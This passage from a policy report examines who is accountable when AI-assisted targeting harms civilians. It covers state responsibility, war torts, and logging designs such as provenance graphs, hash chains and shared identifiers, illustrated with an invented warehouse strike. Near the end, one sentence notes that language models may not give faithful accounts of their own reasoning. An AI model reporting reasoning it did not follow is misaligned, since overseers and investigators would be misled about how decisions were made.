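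Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar to whom Bo was replying, denies that this second gap is unique to machines. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle while genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank commits no crime either. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the existing gap. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable, and she argues that the word "mistake" can hide failures of a whole system. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because militaries do not publish good figures on human error. Bo's argument is stronger here, since neither side can show whether the gap has grown without those figures.

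### Blame for the nearest operator

Someone may be blamed even when nobody is clearly guilty. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology by leaving the nearest human to take the blame. Elish found that after accidents, blame shifted from the automated parts and the people who controlled them to operators with limited knowledge or control. In aviation, for example, pilots remained the focus of blame even as automation took over more of the flying.

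Uneven logging could make this worse. In the warehouse case, the approval software records the officer's name and the exact minute of approval, but the supplier may have kept no record of the meeting where it decided not to display dates. An investigator who follows the best evidence will arrive at the officer, even if the officer had only seconds to approve each target.

Military inquiries only partly fit Elish's argument. The Navy faulted the captain of Gettysburg while it was still repairing the ship's software. But Fogarty found nobody on Vincennes culpable, and the British board blamed no individual for the loss of the Tornado. Armed forces have reasons to protect their own people that an airline or carmaker may not.

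### The case for holding commanders and states responsible

Many governments and lawyers think it is misguided to talk of a responsibility gap. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and Blanchard and Bruun apply the same principle to decision-support systems. SIPRI describes one view that the law requires a single person, such as the commander, to be responsible for the decision and all the judgments behind it. Some government representatives told SIPRI that software could make tracing easier, because users leave evidence of their intent when they set the conditions for an attack in advance.

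This reply works well for one meaning of "responsible". An army can hold the commander answerable for every strike, and dismiss a commander whose staff bombed a warehouse, whatever tool they used. The reply works less well for criminal guilt, because a rule naming the commander in advance is not evidence of what the commander knew. The point about intent is stronger for a weapon that someone programs to attack a particular kind of target than for an assistant that summarises documents for an analyst.

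### State responsibility

A state is responsible for a breach of international law that is attributable to it, even if no individual is proven guilty. State responsibility therefore avoids most of the problem of many hands, because four of the five contributors work for the state and it does not matter which of them failed.

A private supplier's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, for example if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Even when the supplier's conduct does not count as the state's, the state may be responsible for its own failures, such as not testing the ranking tool properly.

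Someone still has to show a breach, and states disagree about accidents. The United States says that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war. Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunctions. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that it might be fairer to treat some possible future systems much like organs of the state.

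In the warehouse case, a claimant would need to show that checking the target was feasible. The contents of the target folder at 09:31 would probably be enough, and the claimant would not have to prove what the officer was thinking. But the state itself holds the folder, and the person seeking it may be a warehouse worker's widow. International law generally gives her no claim of her own, so she would depend on her government to pursue one.

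Hathaway and Khan would put more weight on the state's duty to repair faulty systems. They examined the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors were much more common than officials acknowledged. Incomplete or inaccurate strike logs were among the problems. They argue that prosecuting more individuals would not reduce errors that come from faulty systems. On this approach, the history of a fault matters a great deal. A single outdated entry may be an accident, but repeated ones suggest that the state knew about the problem and did not fix it.

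**Help from an ally.** A state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough or the state must have intended to help with the violation. Suppose an ally had supplied the warehouse entry. If the ally did not know the entry was wrong, it would not be responsible under this rule. The case against it would be much stronger if it had received the correction and kept sending out the old version. To show this, a claimant would need the date of the correction and a list of who received which version.

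The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for their rules. On a broad reading, this obliges a state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations by its partners, even if it never intended to help commit one. If the Hawija strike had been unlawful, the Netherlands would have been responsible for its pilots' actions, even though the intelligence was American.

### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a way to compensate victims without finding a guilty person. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim money, even if no one has committed a crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) began with autonomous weapons, which might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In a later paper, also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the proposal to all weapons. States would pay for civilian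 harm from lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, and courts would still try war criminals.

Most victims receive nothing under the present rules. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) states that in many cases international law requires no payment for innocent civilians whom states kill. According to *Collateral Damages*, the US Foreign Claims Act mainly compensates local people for losses unrelated to combat, such as car accidents. A family may therefore have a legal claim if an army lorry hits them, but may have to hope for a condolence payment if the army bombs them.

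States have also set up special bodies to handle claims from particular conflicts, and have proposed a claims commission for Ukraine. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, argues that these bodies help specific, politically popular groups, and that a permanent system would reach more people.

One serious objection is that a state that paid the same amount for lawful and unlawful strikes might have less reason to care about the difference. Crootof answers that criminal law would still distinguish them, but it would do so only when prosecutors could prove a crime, and proving one was the original difficulty.

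Payments might also be too small to change behaviour. If compensation followed local wages, it might come to $50,000 for each of the 12 workers, or $600,000 in total, which is less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. Much larger payments would be a better deterrent, but could discourage states from joining the system or from intervening to protect civilians elsewhere. Armed groups would probably not pay, so the cost would fall mainly on states that already accept legal obligations.

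A government might also prefer to pay quickly and close the case. The workers' families would have money but might never learn why the army bombed a warehouse. But a state that had to pay in any case would have less reason to withhold its logs.

Under war torts, claimants would still need records, because they would have to show which state dropped the bomb. For four years, people in Hawija could not have done so.

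## Proposals for recording decisions across systems

Militaries could have kept most of the records that investigators lacked in these cases, because the technology is fairly simple. Computer scientists have proposed four main designs: a graph showing which records depended on which others, a flight recorder for AI, a log that reveals tampering, and a single ID number attached to a decision in every system it passes through. No military appears to have published results from testing any of them on targeting software, so the arguments for them rest on civilian experience and worked examples.

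In *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll wrote that records must be accurate and stay intact until someone reviews them. Both qualities must also be evident to the reviewer and to anyone who relies on the review. His *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds that a trace should cover how and why people built a system as well as how it worked. Showing that records are accurate and intact is especially hard for a military, because families in Minab would have to trust a review of classified logs they will never see.

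### Provenance graphs

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording where data came from. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the standard's three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as one version of a database entry. An activity, such as one run of a ranking tool, uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. In the primer's example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart follows the links back to the company that made the chart and the government dataset behind it.

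In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using such methods on chains of systems run by different organisations. The records would cover what led to a decision and what followed from it.

In the invented strike on a food warehouse, suppose the assistant had retrieved the old database entry. Part of the graph might look like this, with dates left out and a prefix for the system that each item belongs to:

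```
entity(db:4471-v1, [prov:label="military vehicle depot"])
entity(db:4471-v2, [prov:label="food warehouse"])
specializationOf(db:4471-v1, db:4471)
specializationOf(db:4471-v2, db:4471)
wasDerivedFrom(rank:row-4471, db:4471-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(llm:answer-88, db:4471-v1)
activity(cmd:approval-31, 09:31, 09:31, [prov:type='cmd:Approval'])
used(cmd:approval-31, rank:row-4471, 09:31)
used(cmd:approval-31, llm:answer-88, 09:31)
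wasAssociatedWith(cmd:approval-31, cmd:officer-7)
```

The two "wasDerivedFrom" lines show that the ranking and the assistant's answer both came from the 2023 version of the entry. An investigator could use them to establish in minutes that the officer had seen the same old claim twice.

To find every approval that rested on the outdated version, the investigator could run this query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching such graphs:

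```
SELECT ?approval WHERE {
  ?approval a cmd:Approval ;
            prov:used/prov:wasDerivedFrom* db:4471-v1 .
}
```

The query lists every approval that used the 2023 version, or anything derived from it through any number of steps. The result would include approval 31. It might also include an approval from the week before for a strike on a bridge that an analyst had nominated because it led to the "depot".

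A similar search would be even more useful before a strike. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance records can trigger automatic responses. If the software had checked pending nominations as soon as someone corrected the entry, it could have warned the officer at 09:20, eleven minutes before the approval and 45 minutes before the bombs fell. In the Minab case, this would have worked only if the analyst's separate tool had also sent its records to the graph.

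The search results depend on how detailed each system's records are. If the ranking tool recorded only that it had read "the database" and produced "a list", a search could return every approval based on that list, up to 140 of them.

Developers can build recording into each application, which keeps the graph small but misses whatever they did not think to include. Or the operating system can record all the data that passes between applications, which misses less but can produce enormous records. Singh and colleagues think a working system would probably need both.

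Even a detailed graph cannot record what the officer thought of the ranking, because software cannot observe it. "Used" might mean only that the ranking was on the officer's screen. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates influence from support, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The graph's links would be the same if the building really had been a depot. They also cannot show whether the officer would have refused the strike without the old entry, and replaying the software would not show this either.

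A missing link is also ambiguous. Nobody opened the drone image of workers unloading flour, so the graph has no line from it to the approval. The line would also be missing if someone had opened the image but the software had failed to record that. *Personal Data and the Internet of Things* (2019) argues that the recording mechanism must guarantee complete and accurate records, and that its designers must state which parts of the system users have to trust.

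A precise technical trace may not lead to one responsible person. Kroll describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after its software tried to fit a number into a format too small for it. Investigators found the fault but spread responsibility among programmers, designers, testers and managers, many of whom could have exposed it beforehand.

### A flight recorder for AI

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" modeled on the aircraft flight recorder. It would continuously record data from the robot's sensors and the state of its control software. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes a similar comparison for AI audit trails, noting that flight recorders capture several types of data every second.

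A flight recorder suits a drone or a missile battery, where the sensors and software are in one place. The Aegis tapes from the USS Vincennes were already close to a flight recorder, but they missed the commanders' displays and the internal voice circuits, which a new recorder should include.

A strike planned through five systems is harder to record, because each system would need a recorder, or the platform underneath would need one that covered them all. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, asks developers to log a model's inputs and outputs. If the model can give different answers to the same input, they should also store any intermediate results needed to reproduce the answer, or justify leaving them out. For a large language model, those results could take up far more space than the answer, so a military would probably store only the answer,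 the inputs and the settings.

Screen recordings take more space than text. At one megabit per second, an hour of video fills 450 megabytes. Recording the screens of 80,000 Maven users for eight hours a day would produce 288 terabytes daily. A still image of the officer's screen at each approval might take one megabyte, or 400 megabytes for 400 strikes. The image would not show what the officer had looked at earlier, but it would show whether the page still read "military vehicle depot" at 09:31.

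Aircraft recorders save space by overwriting old data, since investigators mostly need the final flight. A targeting recorder that did the same would lose evidence like the 2019 correction to the Minab entry.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each line's fingerprint from that line's text and the previous line's fingerprint. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

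| Entry | Fingerprint of the line before | Fingerprint of this line |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14, question about 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 09:14, answer: "an active depot" | 7c1e | b20f |
| 09:31, 4471 approved | b20f | 49d3 |

If someone later changes the answer to "possibly a depot", its fingerprint changes from b20f and no longer matches the copy stored with the approval. The forger could recalculate every later fingerprint too, so the command would have to regularly send the latest one to an office that the forger does not control. If it sent one every hour, nobody could change a record more than an hour old without causing a mismatch.

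*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. One respondent reported that colleagues had made mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. A hash chain would have preserved a record of both the changes and their reversal.

Kroll describes a subtler way to cheat in a computerised lottery, in which the operator can run a fair program millions of times and announce only the result they like. An analyst could likewise ask a language model about a building five times and pass on the one answer that called it a depot. The chain would expose this only if the software logged every answer automatically, rather than letting the analyst choose which to save.

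Hash chains also preserve false entries unchanged. If the Hawija form had been stored in one, the Dutch commander's misleading "no" would still have been there years later.

Few AI systems combine detailed records with protection against tampering. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that tools for tracing how models are trained offer either detailed histories that nobody can verify or unalterable logs that lack detail. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident records for AI agents.

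### One number through every system

Business software often passes one "correlation identifier" through every program that handles a transaction, as the guidance site IF4IT recommends. For a strike, the nomination software could issue a number such as N-2207, and every later system could reject requests without it. This is the cheapest of the four designs, and it might have let Central Command match the al-Qaim strike to that night's list of targets.

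The target number, 4471, identifies the building but not the version of its entry or the particular decision, so it is not enough to link the records across systems. The nomination number, N-2207, would be better, but the earlier records could not include it because it did not exist at 09:02, when the detection model marked the trucks, or in 2023, when an analyst described the site. The nomination would therefore have to list the detections and the version of the entry it was based on, which makes it a small provenance graph.

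Nobody should ever reuse a number, as happened with track 4474 on the morning Vincennes shot down the airliner.

*Koalja* (2019), a design for handling data across networks, keeps two kinds of record that can be checked against each other. Each piece of data carries a log of where it has been, and each system logs everything that passes through it. If the approval software has a record of the assistant's answer but the answer's own log has no matching entry, the investigator knows that one of the two logs is incomplete.

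### Under military conditions

| Condition | Provenance graph | Flight recorder | Hash chain | Shared identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Links arrive late, perhaps after the strike | Keeps recording on the device | Keeps working, but a forger could rewrite entries since the last contact | Works if each unit has its own block of numbers |
| Storage | Large if it covers every data flow | Largest, especially with video | Small | Negligible |
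| Different classification levels | The links may themselves be secret | As secret as anything on the screen | Fingerprints may be able to cross levels | Can cross if the number reveals nothing |
| Allied systems | Allies need a common format | Each ally keeps its own recordings | Allies can swap fingerprints without contents | Allies must agree who issues numbers |
| Enemy capture | Could expose sources | Could expose the most | Needs encryption as well | Exposes little |
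| Staff who write for the record | Shows opened files, not attention | Harder to fool | Preserves misleading entries | No effect |

Security classification causes the most awkward problems. Suppose the correction to entry 4471 came from an informant at the warehouse. Even a link to the report could reveal that the informant existed. The database could publish only a version number and a fingerprint of the text on the less secret network. But someone could guess that the text was "food warehouse", calculate its fingerprint and check for a match. To prevent this, the software would have to add secret random characters to the text before fingerprinting it.

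*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes auditing AI software with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. An intelligence agency might use such a proof to show that an approval relied on the newest version of an entry without revealing the entry, but the proof could not show that the entry was true.

Version numbers and fingerprints would also help inquiries into operations with allies. At Hawija, they would not have let the Dutch officer in Qatar read the American intelligence, but they would have given a Dutch inquiry a list of exactly what to request.

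The enemy may capture logs kept on the front line. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that access to audit trails could help an adversary work out how an algorithm behaves and attack it. A vehicle's computer could encrypt its log with a public key, while headquarters keeps the private key needed to decrypt it. Neither the enemy nor the crew could then read the log. If the vehicle were lost, any records it had not transmitted would still be lost with it.

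Staff may resist or adapt to any of these designs. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents reported that employees had tried to evade record-keeping or had pushed back against it. But 58 thought record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. The respondents were civilians, many of them early in their careers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how soldiers would react, since soldiers face stricter discipline and may have more to hide. If a "reason" box were compulsory, staff would probably paste the same sentence into it each time. Automatic records are harder to game, though an officer who knows that the software counts opened files can open them without reading them.

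### Slower strikes and false assurance

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, complain that governments treat accountability as an operational liability. Commanders have some reason to see it that way. If an officer has 72 seconds for each decision, as the Army's goal implies for a cell of 20 people, spending 20 seconds typing a reason would use more than a quarter of that time. Automatic logging would take almost none of it. If the software required a written reason only when someone overrode a warning, and that happened in 5% of decisions, typing reasons would add an average of one second per decision.

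Logs also help the people who keep them. Engineers can use them to find a failing model sooner, and Singh and colleagues note that provenance records can clear an operator who made the right decision.

The objection that traces can give false assurance is harder to answer. A perfect trace of the Minab strike might have linked the old entry to a recommendation and an approval, even though the building was a school. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) observes that organisations approximate traceability with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These establish how two things relate, but that is not enough to justify acting on either. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if people ignore them.

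The best way to find out whether the records are adequate is to test them before anyone needs them. Each month, an outside team could pick ten strikes at random, including ones that nobody had complained about, and try to reconstruct them within a week. The team would also check whether each target matched its description in the database. If the team could reconstruct only six of the strikes, the command would know that its logs were worse than they looked.

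### Who keeps the records and who can read them

Several recent proposals concern the institutions around the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force, and to preserve logs and readable reasoning. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes monitoring, auditing and logging in its principle of traceability, and cautions that methods for explaining a model's results help only to a limited extent. *Transforming in Contact* (2026) recommends shared data governance and model validation across government agencies. War on the Rocks' *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* proposes that developers keep a separate record of legal and ethical concerns, including possible points of failure. No published trial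 appears to show how any of these proposals works in a targeting cell.

Naming an accountable person would give an investigator somewhere to start. It could also make that person a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, unless developers and database owners kept equally good records.

The command under investigation should not be the only holder of the evidence. An inspector general could automatically receive copies of targeting logs, but a second full set would give spies another target. Holding only the logs' hourly fingerprints would be safer and cheaper. The inspector general could then prove that someone had changed a log, but could not restore a lost one.

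*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the operator of the layer that coordinates several AI agents the job of keeping audit trails coherent. This makes engineering sense, but if a contractor runs that layer, as could happen on NGC2, someone else should hold a copy of the audit trails.

**Automatic preservation.** A report of civilian harm from a soldier, a hospital or a group such as Airwars could automatically trigger a freeze on deleting the relevant records. The command may not know which strike caused the harm, so the freeze would have to cover records from an area and a period, along with the older entries they link to. Because many reports arrive late, it may be simpler to keep everything from the start. At one gigabyte per strike, records for the 17,000 targets that Airwars counted in 40 days would take up 17 terabytes, which fits on a single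 large hard drive.

**Procurement terms.** A contract could set the format, retention and copying of logs. It could also require the supplier to accept the shared identifier and to keep old versions of its models for a fixed number of years, even after the contract ends. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require AI systems to produce faithful reasoning and declare any limits on how well people can interpret them. Experiments on written reasoning give little reason to think suppliers can promise faithfulness yet, so the declaration may be the more useful requirement.

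**Cleared investigators from outside the chain of command** could examine classified logs and publish what went wrong without naming sources. They would also need to search the systems themselves, with a technician who knows where the records are kept. The Sorgdrager commission missed the Hawija video partly because nobody forwarded its requests to the air bases that held it. People with the clearance, the technical skill and no ties to the military or its suppliers would be hard to find.

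**Disclosure of AI use.** A military could include in every civilian harm assessment a short account of what AI software did at each step. This would be much more informative than stating only that AI was used, which will soon be true of almost every strike, and it need not reveal how the software works. For the van near Barisha, if Manson's account is right, one sentence would have been enough to say that software detected the vehicle and a person judged it hostile. If the military had disclosed this in 2019, Barakat could have asked for the detection log when he made his claim.
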